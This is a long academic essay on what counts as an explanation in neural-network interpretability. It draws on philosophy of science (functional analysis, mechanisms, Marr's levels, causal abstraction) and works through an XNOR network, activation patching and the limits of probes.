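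The mapping requirement is stricter the more of a model has to correspond to the mechanism. In a separate 2011 paper, which Ross quotes, Kaplan asked only that at least one variable correspond to at least one component, and added that explanations improve as researchers include more of the relevant detail. This is a low bar, since a formula that predicted a language model's answers from one real activation and a dozen invented quantities would arguably meet it.

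Ross objects to the idea that more detail makes a better explanation. Neuroscientists often reduce the Hodgkin-Huxley model to two variables, one for whatever drives the voltage up and one for whatever brings it down, and study the shape of the curve they trace together. Neurons with different ion channels can share the same shape. The simplified model helps explain why such different cells behave alike, and adding the channels of any one cell would obscure the answer. Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, raises similar difficulties from other work in computational neuroscience. These objections show that some good explanations leave out nearly all of the mechanism. But they concern what many systems have in common, and explaining how one particular cell fires still requires describing its channels.

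### Three meanings of "functional"

Researchers use "functional" to describe accounts of what a system is for, analyses of its capacities and descriptions of its working parts. These differ greatly in how much information they give about the system.

An explanation by purpose, or telic explanation, cites what something is for. For example, the *Open Encyclopedia* mentions the proposal that people remember particular events because doing so helps them cope with the limits of their general beliefs about other people. If some process selected a thing for its effect, the effect helps to explain why the thing exists. Training does this to some extent, since it strengthens whatever reduces a network's error. But a thing keeps its purpose even when it fails at it, so a chatbot built to give true answers still has that purpose when it makes things up.

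The philosopher Robert Cummins proposed a different kind of functional explanation in 1975 and developed it in a 1983 book. He analyses a capacity by breaking it down into simpler capacities and showing that exercising these in the right order amounts to exercising the original one. Weiskopf describes Cummins's example of an afterimage, the patch that stays in view after a bright flash. If a person looks at a wall and walks towards it, the afterimage seems to shrink. Cummins explains this by the abilities to detect an object, to register the size of its image on the retina, to judge its distance, and to work out its apparent size from the last two. The patch on the retina stays the same size, so if the visual system multiplies image size by distance, walking from four metres away to two makes the afterimage look half as big.

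All these simpler capacities belong to the whole person. The analysis doesn't assign them to parts of the brain, and Cummins accepted that it may put no limits on what those parts are.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, want researchers to uncover the "functional organisation" of AI systems, meaning the organised activities of the components that matter for the system's behaviour. Although they call it functional, this is close to a mechanism. Their main example is a circuit that Chris Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 weights. Its early units respond to simple striped patterns, later ones combine these into lines and slight curves, and the last ones respond to curves.

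Olah's team followed the connections from the curve units back to the input. They used artificial images to check that the units respond to curves in general, rather than to a few familiar curved objects. Then they set the weights of a new network by hand, following the same plan, and it responded to images much as the original did. A Cummins-style analysis could have stopped at "the network finds lines and assembles them into curves". Kästner and Crook also expect researchers to locate each of these steps in particular parts of the network.

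### Are functional analyses unfinished mechanisms?

*Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (Piccinini and Craver, 2011) argues that a functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism that omits some of its structure. Once researchers fill in the missing structure, the analysis becomes a full mechanistic explanation. In a blog post about the paper, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini concluded that psychology is not independent of neuroscience, because both describe the same mechanisms.

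Craver had earlier warned that words such as "encode", "process" and "represent" can hide the gaps in a sketch. He calls them filler terms when they stand for an activity that nobody has described. They do no harm as long as researchers remember that work remains, but otherwise they give an illusion of understanding. Interpretability research relies heavily on the same words. The claim that "the middle layers encode the sentiment of the text, and later layers process it" is a sketch until someone shows which pattern of activations carries the sentiment and what the later layers compute from it.

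Craver also objects that a functional analysis may describe only one way a system could have a capacity. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply, because log(*ab*) = log *a* + log *b*, and sliding one stick along the other adds the lengths. Most people do not multiply like this. Craver calls an account of a merely possible method a how-possibly model, in contrast to a how-actually model, which describes the parts and activities that really produce the result. He thinks that Cummins sometimes wrote as if any sequence of steps from input to output would be enough to explain a capacity.

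How-possibly models can help test claims about what is necessary. In *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) consider what language models can show about human language. Some linguists hold that children could not learn grammar without strong inborn constraints. If a network learns a grammatical pattern without a constraint thought necessary for it, this counts against the claim that the constraint is necessary, although children may still have it. Suzuki and Sugawara conclude that current language models do not explain how people actually produce language, since this would require a closer match between the networks and the brain.

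Weiskopf replies to Craver that researchers can test a functional analysis without knowing the parts. Suppose a psychologist explains a child's ability to do division as a combination of the abilities to copy numbers, multiply and add. The psychologist can test separately for each of these abilities. In Weiskopf's view, a how-possibly account becomes a how-actually account as the evidence for it grows, and this evidence can be about capacities as well as parts. He also thinks that the idea of a sketch blurs the important difference between leaving out detail, which is often harmless, and naming parts that do not exist, which is a serious error.

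Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, proposes a compromise in which whether a functional analysis is complete depends on what it is meant to explain. A full explanation of a single event must include everything that made a difference to it, including the parts involved, so a functional analysis of the event is incomplete, as Piccinini and Craver claim. But a functional analysis can be enough to explain a general type of behaviour, which different brains may produce in different ways, or why one thing happened rather than another.

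An experiment that the psychologist Saul Sternberg published in 1969 illustrates the last case. Sternberg showed people a list of numbers, waited, then showed them a test number and asked whether it had been on the list. They took as long to answer "yes" as "no". Sternberg concluded that they unconsciously compared the test number with every item before answering. If they had stopped at the first match, a list of six would have required 3.5 comparisons on average for a "yes" and six for a "no", so "yes" answers should have been faster. Checking the whole list explains the equal times without referring to any part of the brain.

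Rumana traces the dispute to the nature of tasks. If the standard for doing a task correctly is independent of the mechanism that does it, a functional analysis contains something that no description of the mechanism can supply. This seems right for at least some tasks that people give to neural networks, such as addition, where the rules of arithmetic rather than the network's weights determine which answers are mistakes.

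Weiskopf and Rumana make a good case that functional analyses can explain in their own right, but their case is weaker for someone who wants to know how a particular network works. Psychologists often stop at capacities because they cannot take a brain apart, but researchers can inspect and alter every part of a network. Testing for capacities separately is also less reliable with a network, because it may pass a test of multiplication by a method that no psychologist would think to rule out.

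### Marr's three levels

In a 1982 book on vision, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the steps it follows, and the implementation level covers the physical device that carries out those steps.

Edge detection in an image can be described at three levels. At the computational level, the task is to find places where the brightness changes abruptly, which is useful because the outlines of objects usually produce such changes. At the algorithmic level, one method is to take the differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels, then the differences between those differences, and look for a change of sign. A row of pixels with brightness 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50 has first differences of 0, 0, 40, 0, 0 and second differences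 of 0, 40, −40, 0. The edge is where 40 changes to −40. At the implementation level, a computer chip or the cells of an eye might do the calculation.

The kinds of explanation fit these levels only roughly:

| Marr's level | Kinds of explanation that belong there | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Phenomenal, telic | Marr wanted both the exact function and the reason for computing it. A phenomenal account can omit the reason, and a telic account can omit the function. |
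| Algorithmic | Cummins's functional analysis, many causal-mechanistic explanations of networks | A functional analysis can list the steps without locating them in any part of the network. |
| Implementation | Causal-mechanistic explanations of hardware | Weights and activations are neither clearly hardware nor clearly an algorithm. |

Because a network is itself a program, its weights and activations are hard to classify as either an algorithm or the device that carries it out. The weights belong to the algorithm when compared with the chips that run the network, but they look more like the device when compared with a short description such as "find lines, then join them into curves".

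Marr's levels also differ from the levels in a mechanism. Marr's three levels all describe the same thing, whereas mechanists such as Craver move to a lower level by dividing a thing into its parts, which they can divide again. The *Open Encyclopedia* notes another disagreement, over whether the computational level is independent of the details of implementation. Marr insisted that it is, while others, including Piccinini, hold that researchers need those details to judge whether a computational explanation is correct.

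### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a standard set of questions for comparing AI models, and a model's score on it is a phenomenal description in a single number. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, list several reasons why a score may mislead even as a description. Developers may optimise a model for the test rather than for the ability it is meant to measure. The questions and answers may also have leaked into the training data. GPT-4, for example, did much worse than its reported results when tested on programming problems from the website Codeforces that had not appeared in its training data.

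A high score may also measure a different ability in a model than in a person. In 2023, Michal Kosinski gave GPT-3 tests that psychologists use to check whether children understand that other people can have false beliefs, and it did about as well as nine-year-olds. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the questions that didn't alter the reasoning they required, and the model's performance dropped sharply. Psychologists can infer an ability from children's scores because they have independent grounds for their assumptions about how children solve the tests. Those assumptions may not hold for a language model, which could have picked up patterns from similar stories in its training data.

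Millière and Buckner add that a system can perform badly despite having the relevant competence, as well as perform well without it. People who can do arithmetic still make mistakes when they are tired or distracted, and some of a model's errors may likewise have causes other than a lack of ability.

They also criticise what they call the "Re-description Fallacy", which is to treat the question of what a model can do as settled because it only predicts the next token or multiplies matrices. Both statements are true of every language model, so neither explains why one succeeds at a task where another fails. Sceptics about AI can therefore mistake a description for an explanation, just as enthusiasts can when they cite a high score.

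### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's error to the resources that went into training it. A common form is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*L* is the model's average error in predicting text, *N* is its number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. Researchers find the other values by training many models and fitting the curve to the results. If *α* were 0.3, each doubling of the number of weights would reduce the second term by about 19%. *E* is the error that would remain however large the model and its training data became.

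Like the ideal gas law, this is general and can be very useful for prediction, but it doesn't describe any part of a network or any step of its computation. It is nomological in form and phenomenal in content. It also doesn't fit obviously into any of Marr's levels, because they describe a finished system, while it covers a whole family of models and how developers trained them.

A scaling law is still more explanatory than a barometer reading, because developers can change a model's error by changing the number of weights, while moving a barometer's needle cannot prevent a storm. The law can therefore help to explain why a large model predicts text better than a small one that had the same training. It does not explain what the large model does with its extra weights, or why the model gives a particular answer. The formula also does not show when it will stop holding. A new design or training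 method may change the fitted values, and researchers would need to know why the law holds to anticipate this.

### Behaviour as evidence for mechanisms

Williams and colleagues consider it misleading at best to contrast interpretability research with the study of behaviour, as interpretability researchers often do. The failings of benchmarks seem to justify the contrast, but researchers already depend on behaviour when they judge an intervention by its effect on the output. Williams and colleagues argue that purely behavioural studies, with no access to a model's internals, can contribute a good deal more.

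A description of behaviour can establish what needs explaining. A mechanism is always a mechanism for something, so an explanation has to start from an accurate account of that thing, including when it fails. Craver makes the same point about nerve cells. Tetrodotoxin, a pufferfish poison, stops nerve cells from firing, and anyone who understands how they fire should be able to say why. For a language model, the equivalent is a careful record of which questions it gets wrong and how its answers change when someone rewords the questions. Without this record, researchers may look for the mechanism of an ability that the model does not have.

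Behaviour can also rule out mechanisms. Williams and colleagues recommend testing unusual cases, looking for patterns in a model's failures and searching for the behavioural "signatures" of particular algorithms. Sternberg's experiment used response times as a signature. The Pizza algorithm's low confidence about certain pairs of numbers is another, although a benchmark that records only right and wrong answers would not show it.

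Such evidence narrows the possibilities but seldom leaves just one. Sternberg's results also fit a search that compares all the items at once but works more slowly on longer lists. Behavioural tests can also cover only a tiny fraction of the inputs a model might receive. Kästner and Crook give this as their main reason for studying a system's components as well, particularly where failures would be dangerous, as in an airport weapons scanner.

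Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. They say ordinary reliability testing could not have predicted this. Highlighting the label as the part of the image that mattered most would not have explained why CLIP relied on it and ignored the fruit. Researchers found the reason inside the network, where some units respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. But knowing that such units exist is not enough to predict whether CLIP will classify an image by the object or the word when they disagree, and the simplest way to find out was to test it on an image like the labelled apple.

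## What makes an explanation causal and mechanistic?

Behaviour can rule out some mechanisms, but researchers have to make claims about causes inside a network to describe the mechanism it uses. The causal-mechanistic requirement in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition combines two philosophers' ideas of what a cause is. Wesley Salmon held that a continuous physical process connects a cause to its effect, and James Woodward holds that changing a cause makes a difference to its effect. The two ideas usually apply to the same causes, but an experiment on a neural network can meet Woodward's standard and still leave out most of the process that Salmon required.

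### Causes as continuous processes

Salmon at first thought that statistical relevance was enough for an explanation. By the late 1970s he had concluded that explanatory information has to be causal, and he developed this view in his 1984 book *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World*. In *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation*, Woodward judged the book the most interesting general treatment of the subject since Hempel's.

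*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) summarises the two ingredients of Salmon's account, processes and interactions. A process keeps its characteristics over time, and an interaction is a meeting between processes that changes them lastingly. A causal process can carry a mark. For example, a car that scrapes a wall still has the scratch a mile later. The car's shadow moves just as smoothly, but if it passes over a post it bends and then recovers its shape, so it is not a causal process. Salmon later replaced marks with conserved quantities such as energy and momentum, as when one billiard ball makes another move by passing momentum to it.

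Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on this tradition when they ask for a continuous chain from cause to effect "without any unexplained gaps". The idea of continuity applies to neural networks, although the physics does not carry over directly, because activations are numbers and have no momentum to exchange. An input can affect a network's output only through the connections between them, so an explanation without gaps follows the influence along those connections from input to output.

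### Causes as difference-makers

Woodward's account, set out in a 2003 book, starts from experiments. Roughly, *X* is a cause of *Y* if some intervention on *X* would change *Y*, where an intervention changes *X* without affecting *Y* by any other route. Medical trials follow this logic. When patients choose whether to take a pill, those who take it may recover faster because they were healthier to begin with. Assigning the pill by coin toss makes the pill the likely reason for any large difference in recovery, because the coin toss can't affect anyone's health in any other way.

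Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, adopt this view. Like Craver, they expect an explanation to answer "what if" questions and to give some control, at least in principle.

Neural networks suit this approach unusually well, because a researcher can set one activation to any value and recompute everything that depends on it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can hold claims about networks to the highest standard of experimental testing.

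### Where the two ideas come apart

Some causes make a difference without any connecting process. If a plant dies because a gardener forgot to water it, the omission is a cause on Woodward's account, because watering would have saved the plant. But no process ran from the gardener to the plant. There can also be a connecting process that makes no difference to the outcome being explained. A billiard cue can leave chalk on one ball, which passes some of it to a second ball. An unbroken process connects the cue to the chalk on the second ball, but the chalk doesn't affect whether that ball drops into the pocket.

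Activation patching is the important case for neural networks. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome". A researcher copies the activations of one middle layer from the Italy run into the France run, and the model now outputs "Rome". The copied activations make a difference to the output, but the experiment does not show how the model got from the word "Italy" to those activations, or what the later layers did with them.

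Machamer and colleagues write a mechanism as *A* → *B* → *C*, where each arrow stands for an activity. If nobody can specify the activity behind an arrow, the explanation has a gap. In the example, *A* is the word "Italy", *B* is the copied activations and *C* is the answer. The experiment shows that *B* affects *C*, but it doesn't specify the activity behind either arrow.

A researcher can trace a more detailed route by repeating the patching experiment at every layer and every position in the text to find where the relevant information is at each stage. But explaining how each step leads to the next also requires working out what the components compute. Nanda and colleagues did this for a network trained on modular addition by finding the trigonometric identities in its weights.

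### Parts, activities and organisation

Machamer, Darden and Craver are new mechanists, philosophers whose account of mechanisms draws more on biology than on physics. They define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. For example, when one nerve cell signals to another, it releases molecules that drift across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities, and releasing, drifting and binding are activities. Organisation includes timing and position, such as the cells being close enough together for the molecules to arrive.

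Machamer and colleagues insist on activities because the word "cause" is too general to explain much. Saying that penicillin cures pneumonia doesn't tell a biologist what it does to the bacteria. Similarly, "this attention head copies the name" is more informative than "this attention head causes the answer". They think that Salmon's exchanges of energy and momentum may be all there is to some basic interactions in physics, but a description in those terms would leave out most of what biologists know about how molecules bind, unwind or block a channel.

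Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005), in *Explanation*, similarly define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and their organisation. In the heart, the chambers contract and relax and the valves stop blood from flowing backwards, but these operations pump blood only if they happen in the right order.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen argue that biologists "explain why by explaining how". In the last phase of respiration, cells consume oxygen and produce ATP, a molecule that stores energy, in a ratio of 1:3. A law stating this ratio would only group the cases together. The explanation is that the main process that makes ATP occurs three times in a sequence of reactions that ends by forming water. Bechtel and Abrahamsen also found 302 journal article titles containing both "mechanism" and "protein synthesis", but none containing both "law" and "protein synthesis".

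Bechtel and Abrahamsen worry that defining a mechanism by its start and finish, as Machamer and colleagues do, encourages people to think of mechanisms as linear, whereas a living mechanism responds continuously to the larger system around it. This is less of a problem for neural networks. The definition fits a transformer well because a single run starts with an input and finishes with an output distribution.

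*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) applies new mechanist philosophy to AI as a research method. Researchers first decompose a network's behaviour into simpler operations, then locate each operation in particular components. They may then recompose the parts into a working model, as Olah's team did when they set the weights of a curve detector by hand.

Rabiza also notes that every mechanism rests in principle on fundamental physics, but in practice explanations stop at parts that people in the field regard as unproblematic. On this basis, a reasonable reading of the demand for a chain without gaps is that no step should be missing and each step should be an operation the reader already understands, such as comparing two numbers. If the demand covered every multiplication, only a complete list of the network's arithmetic would satisfy it, and that list would be useless.

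### Explaining events and explaining capacities

Causal explanations can be etiological or constitutive. An etiological explanation cites the earlier causes of an event, as when a doctor says that a patient's heart stopped because a clot had blocked an artery. A constitutive explanation describes the parts that make a capacity possible, as when a textbook explains how the parts of the heart pump blood.

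The parts of a mechanism make up its capacity by working together. The heart's pumping, for example, is the coordinated work of its chambers and valves. This differs from the way a spark causes a fire, because the spark comes before the fire, while the work of the chambers and valves happens during the pumping.

Varma and colleagues' theory of circuit efficiency is etiological, because it describes how training replaced one kind of circuit with another. Nanda and colleagues' account of the trained adder is constitutive. Mixing the two kinds of explanation causes confusion about what belongs in a mechanism. Rabiza, for example, lists activation, backpropagation and error minimisation together as activities of a network's components. Backpropagation calculates how to adjust the weights during training, so it helps explain how a network acquired an ability, but it plays no part when the trained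 network answers a question.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi mainly want to explain how networks generalise, which is a capacity, but they describe the explanation as a chain from cause to effect, which suits an event better. The mismatch matters little here, because a transformer's components act in a fixed order and listing their operations gives the causal chain behind any single output. If the same list holds for all the relevant inputs, it also explains the capacity to generalise.

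### Causal models and interventions

Geiger, Harding and Icard use a theory called causal abstraction to make these ideas precise enough to test. The theory specifies when a short algorithm is a correct high-level description of a complicated network.

A causal model consists of a set of variables and a rule for each variable, which computes its value from the values of others. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a circuit with four inputs, *A*₁ to *A*₄, each of which is 0 or 1. The circuit contains three XNOR gates. An XNOR gate outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. The rules are

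*B*₁ = XNOR(*A*₁, *A*₂)

*B*₂ = XNOR(*A*₃, *A*₄)

*C* = XNOR(*B*₁, *B*₂)

The circuit compares the items within each pair and then compares the two results. It outputs 1 if both pairs match or if neither does. Psychologists have used a version of this task with shapes and faces to test abstract thought, since it requires judging a relation between relations. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

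An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value. If someone sets *B*₂ to 1, it no longer depends on *A*₃ and *A*₄, and *C* equals *B*₁. The rest of the circuit works as before.

A neural network is also a causal model, with activations as its variables and the network's arithmetic as its rules. Call the network *L*, for low-level, and the algorithm *H*, for high-level. To compare them, a researcher needs two translations. The first, τ, turns the network's values into the algorithm's values. The second, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. *H* is an exact transformation of *L* if

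τ(Run(*L* with *i*)) = Run(*H* with ω(*i*))

for every intervention *i* that ω covers. "Run" stands for the values of all the variables once the model has finished its calculation. The left side means that the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. The right side means that the researcher translates the intervention first and then runs the algorithm. The two routes have to lead to the same values.

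Constructive abstraction also requires each variable in the algorithm to have its own group of variables in the network, with no overlap between groups. A separate function for each group converts the group's values into a value of the matching algorithm variable. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if it is an exact transformation of the network under the translations built from these groups and functions.

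Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that every such simplification can be broken down into three operations: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. They illustrate the last with the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, saying that it pecked because the target was crimson is misleading, since it would also have pecked at a scarlet one. Merging the shades of red into one value gives a better explanation with less detail.

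### A network that implements the circuit

Geiger, Harding and Icard then describe a small network with 13 variables: four inputs, two layers of four units, and one output. It uses ReLU, the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero. The first layer computes

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

*h*₃ = ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₄), *h*₄ = ReLU(*x*₄ − *x*₃)

The second layer computes

*k*₁ = ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄), *k*₂ = ReLU(*h*₃ + *h*₄ − *h*₁ − *h*₂)

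*k*₃ = ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂), *k*₄ = ReLU(*h*₃ + *h*₄)

and the output is

*y* = ReLU(*k*₁ + *k*₂ − 0.99*k*₃ − 0.99*k*₄)

In the mapping between the circuit and the network, *A*₁ to *A*₄ correspond to the four inputs. *B*₁ corresponds to *h*₁ and *h*₂ together and has the value 1 if they are equal. *B*₂ corresponds to *h*₃ and *h*₄ in the same way. *C* corresponds to *y* and has the value 1 if *y* is zero or less. Nothing in the circuit corresponds to the network's second layer.

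When the input is 1, 0, 0, 1, neither pair matches. The first layer gives 1, 0, 0, 1. In the second layer, *k*₁ and *k*₂ are both 0, because the two pairs differ by the same amount, and *k*₃ and *k*₄ are both 1. The output is ReLU(−0.99 − 0.99) = 0, which translates to *C* = 1. The circuit also gives *C* = 1, because *B*₁ and *B*₂ are both 0 and therefore equal.

In the input 1, 1, 1, 0, only the first pair matches. The first layer gives 0, 0, 1, 0 and the second gives 0, 1, 0, 1. The output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which translates to *C* = 0 because it is above zero. In the circuit, *B*₁ is 1 and *B*₂ is 0, so *C* is also 0.

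These two runs show only that the outputs agree. To test the inner steps, a researcher can use an interchange intervention, which is this framework's name for activation patching. The researcher runs a model on one input, the base, but sets some variables to the values they have on another input, the source. In this example, the base is 1, 1, 1, 0, the source is 1, 0, 0, 1, and the researcher swaps the part that corresponds to *B*₁. In the network, *h*₁ and *h*₂ change from 0, 0 to 1, 0, so the first layer becomes 1, 0, 1, 0. The second layer becomes 0, 0, 1, 1, and the output falls from 0.01 to 0. In the circuit, the same swap sets *B*₁ to 0, so it now equals *B*₂ and *C* changes from 0 to 1.

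| Run | First layer | Second layer | *y* | Network's answer | *B*₁, *B*₂ | Circuit's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| Input 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Input 1, 1, 1, 0 with *h*₁ and *h*₂ from the first run | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |

The last two output weights must be negative. With +0.99, the first run would give 1.98 instead of 0, and the answer would be wrong. The network does not need *k*₃ and *k*₄ when the inputs are only 0 and 1, but they matter for other numbers. For example, the pairs (3, 0) and (1, 0) are both unequal, so the right answer is 1, but *k*₁ + *k*₂ is 2 because the numbers differ by 3 in one pair and by 1 in the other. Subtracting 0.99 × (3 + 1) = 3.96 takes the total below zero and corrects the answer.

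The agreement holds for every possible swap between inputs of 0 and 1. Whatever the source, *h*₁ + *h*₂ and *h*₃ + *h*₄ are each 0 or 1, so there are four cases. The output is 0 when the two sums are equal and 0.01 when they differ, as the circuit predicts. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues used a computer to check the agreement for a larger network that compares three shapes. That task has 81 inputs, which makes 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 of a base with two.

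The match breaks down if someone forces the network into a state that no such input produces. Suppose a researcher sets *h*₁ and *h*₂ to 1 and leaves *h*₃ and *h*₄ at 0. Since *h*₁ equals *h*₂, the first pair counts as matching under the translation, so the circuit's answer is 1. But the network's output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, so its answer is 0. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore restrict constructive abstraction to interventions that use values the network reaches on its inputs.

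### What the abstraction leaves out

The example also shows how Salmon's idea of a cause differs from Woodward's. When a pair matches, both of its first-layer units are 0 and add nothing to the next layer. Replacing these zeros changes the answer, which is enough for Woodward to count them as causes. They are harder to describe as causes in Salmon's sense, as something that travels from the input to the output, although the chip that runs the network does have to store and move them.

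The circuit is also a perfect abstraction of the network, even though it ignores the second layer. It correctly predicts the effect of swapping *h*₁ and *h*₂, but it does not show how the network compares the two pairs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would want an explanation to include this step too. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation and a network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate values also closely match the network's activations at each layer. The missing step is easy to add here, since *k*₁ and *k*₂ measure how far apart the two pairs are. But in a model with dozens of layers, an abstraction with three variables could leave out nearly all the intermediate steps.

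Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, propose a stricter kind of abstraction that might help. It matches both the effects of interventions and the individual rules of the algorithm to parts of the network. They do not yet know how often typical examples meet this standard. They also report that researchers have several closely related definitions of causal abstraction and do not agree on which one suits which situation.

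### Variables spread across many units

Geiger and two co-authors built their example by hand, so each variable has its own units. Training rarely separates variables this neatly. When Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on the same comparison task, they could not find a constructive abstraction by grouping its units, but they found one after rotating the activation space, which means describing the same activations along different axes.

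An example in *Causal Abstraction* shows why this helps. Suppose two units store the values *u* and *v* along axes tilted by 20°:

unit 1 = 0.94*u* + 0.34*v*

unit 2 = 0.94*v* − 0.34*u*

Neither unit holds *u* alone, so swapping either one changes a mixture of the two values. To swap only *u*, a researcher rotates the activations back by 20°, replaces *u*, and rotates them forward again. Researchers call this a distributed interchange intervention. In a real network, they don't know the angle in advance, so they train the rotation on examples.

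Geiger, Harding and Icard accept such re-descriptions in their definition of implementation. A network implements an algorithm if, after a suitable translation of the network's variables, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. It is hard to decide how much freedom to allow in the translation, because with enough freedom one network can fit rival algorithms.

### Scoring approximate agreement

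Exact abstraction either holds or fails, and it almost never holds for large models. Millière and Buckner say that research on language models aims for approximate causal abstraction instead. To measure it, a researcher has to choose which interventions to test, how to compare the two results of each intervention, and how to combine the comparisons into one number.

The most common measure is interchange intervention accuracy:

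accuracy = (swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output) / (all swaps tested)

If the base and the source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing and the measure is just ordinary accuracy. A behavioural test is therefore a special case that includes none of the informative swaps.

Suppose a researcher studying the XNOR network wrongly matched *B*₁ to *h*₁ alone, instead of to *h*₁ and *h*₂ together. The network and the circuit would still agree on all 16 inputs, but they would agree after only 176 of the 256 possible swaps of *B*₁, for an accuracy of 69%. The failures include every swap from an input that begins 0, 1 into an input that begins with a matching pair. These swaps fail because *h*₂ encodes the mismatch in the first input, and the researcher copied only *h*₁.

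Research on language models uses the same measure. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition to locate the variables of a given algorithm in a model's activations. The competition scored each entry by the proportion of examples in which a swap changed the model's output as the algorithm predicted, and called this score "faithfulness".

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports results for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier proposed an algorithm for this task, in which some attention heads detect the repeated name and steer later heads, called name movers, away from it. The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output.

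*Circuit Condensation* tests both steps with interchange interventions on GPT-2, in three runs of 200 prompt pairs each. Swapping the output of the name movers had the predicted effect in 99.5% of cases. Swapping the output of the earlier heads had the predicted effect in only 64.5%, when guessing between the two names would be right about half the time. The first result is weaker evidence for the algorithm, because name movers act so close to the output that replacing their result is nearly the same as replacing the answer. The second tests the more interesting claim.

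The main aim of that research was to retrain the model so that its circuit became more concentrated. After retraining, accuracy for the earlier heads rose to 93%. Wang and colleagues' algorithm therefore describes the retrained model much better than the original. Retraining could help a developer who wants a model people can understand, but it does not improve the explanation of GPT-2 itself.

Swaps can also work in one direction and often fail in the other. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) reports tests of a small Google model, gemma-2-2b, on multiple-choice questions. The researchers found a part of the model's activations that seemed to carry the position of the right answer. When they copied this part from questions with digit-labelled options into questions with the original labels, the model chose the source question's answer position in 92.4–95.8% of cases. When they copied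 it into digit-labelled questions, the model did so in only 45.3–49.3% of cases. The model still answered 95% of the digit-labelled questions correctly, so it apparently relies on something else for many of them, and its accuracy alone would not reveal this.

A score below 100% does not always count against an explanation. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that follows the XNOR circuit except that it wrongly treats one unequal pair as equal. The simple circuit, together with the fact that the network misrepresents one pair, may explain the mistake better than a more complicated algorithm that has the exception built in and fits the network perfectly. It may also be more useful for predicting what the network will do with new inputs.

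### Why a probe is not enough

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. They might record the activations at one layer for thousands of film reviews, train a probe to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and find that it is right 95% of the time on new reviews. This accuracy shows that the sentiment of a review can be predicted from the activations, but not that the network judges sentiment at that layer and uses the judgement later.

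The probe's success shows only that the activations and the sentiment go together, which is statistical relevance. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, and also Geiger, Harding and Icard, draw on three conditions that Harding proposed in 2023 for saying that activations represent a property:

- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property, so a probe can read it.
- **Use.** The network uses this information for its task, so removing it makes the network do worse.
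- **Misrepresentation.** The activations can be wrong about the property. For example, patching in activations from another input can make the network treat its own input as having a property it lacks.

A probe tests only the first condition, and a unit can meet that condition without affecting the network's answer. For example, we could give the XNOR network's second layer a fifth unit that computes *h*₁ + *h*₂ and has an output weight of zero. The new unit would be 0 when the first pair matches and 1 when it does not, so a probe could read the comparison from it without error. But the network would multiply this unit by zero, so changing it could not affect the answer. The original *h*₁ and *h*₂ do meet the other two conditions. In the worked example, swapping their values made the network treat the matching pair 1, 1 as a mismatch.

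A probe may also perform part of the computation itself. The network's four inputs contain all the information needed to tell whether the first pair matches, and a probe with a few units of its own could learn to compare *x*₁ with *x*₂. It would then succeed even before the network has compared anything. Using very simple probes reduces this risk, but a simple probe can still read information that the network never uses.

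Nor can better statistics solve the problem. The usual measure of how much activations *h* reveal about a property *Z* is their mutual information, and it is symmetric:

*I*(*h*; *Z*) = *I*(*Z*; *h*)

It has the same value whichever of the two causes the other, and it can be high when a third factor causes both. More data would make the estimate more precise but would not show what the network does with the information.

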